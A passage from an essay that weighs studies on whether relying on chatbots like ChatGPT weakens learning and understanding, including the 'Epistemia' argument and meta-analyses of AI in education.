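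An earlier experiment by Stadler and colleagues, which Marois and colleagues also describe, came closer to testing understanding because it required more than recall. Participants had to recommend what to do about nanoparticles in sunscreen, where the evidence is disputed. ChatGPT users found the task less demanding than Google users did, but gave weaker justifications for their recommendations. However, the two groups may have read different information, which Melumad and Yun's second experiment prevented.

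Reviews of many studies don't resolve the disagreement. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large reviews published in 2025 generally found that students learned more with language models. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials of personalised learning aids with 955 students and finds an average gain in knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations. The results varied so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88. Whether a student learns more with AI seems to depend heavily on what the AI does for her.

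### The feeling of having understood

Some critics argue that people lose something even when they notice no difference. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which fluent, plausible text takes the place of weighing evidence. The user feels that she has an answer, but she hasn't judged whether to believe it. According to the paper, this harm "does not depend on error rates", so a chatbot that was always right would cause it too.

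The article is a theoretical argument with no experiment. Its only source for the claim that users feel they possess an answer without having done the work is a 2002 paper by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked. This shows that people can easily overestimate their understanding, but the study involved no chatbot, so it can't show that a fluent AI answer makes the problem worse, or that it is worse than a fluent encyclopedia.

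Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite research showing that people treat smooth writing and a confident manner as signs of truth. This tendency helps explain why users might believe a wrong answer, as some did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with long explanations, but it is much weaker evidence that they lose anything by believing a correct one.

Two of the learning experiments count against the idea that users generally mistake an answer for understanding. Melumad and Yun's participants said they had learned less from summaries. Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate how much AI had changed their test scores, and those who had been allowed to use it came close to the measured effect. But people's impressions aren't always accurate. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which students who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse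 on a test than those who studied in the usual way.

Part of the argument for Epistemia concerns the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that language models cannot track how likely they are to be wrong. This seems too strong, since Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. And even if a model evaluated nothing, its user still might. The woman with the two medicines evaluated the answer when she looked for the leaflet. A patient who takes her doctor's word evaluates less than that, and Hardwig would say she may still be reasonable.

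### Is there a loss when the answer is correct?

Melumad and Yun's second experiment gives the best reason to think that people who only accept a correct answer understand less, but it found a loss in what they did with the information. It did not show that they also understood less. Ju's result suggests that people can also remember less of a text when an AI helps them summarise it, but that doesn't show that they understand it less either.

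Any such loss also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone who would have spent an hour comparing websites may learn less from a correct summary. But if the woman would otherwise have taken both tablets without asking anyone, she loses no understanding by being told "no", because she wasn't going to acquire any.
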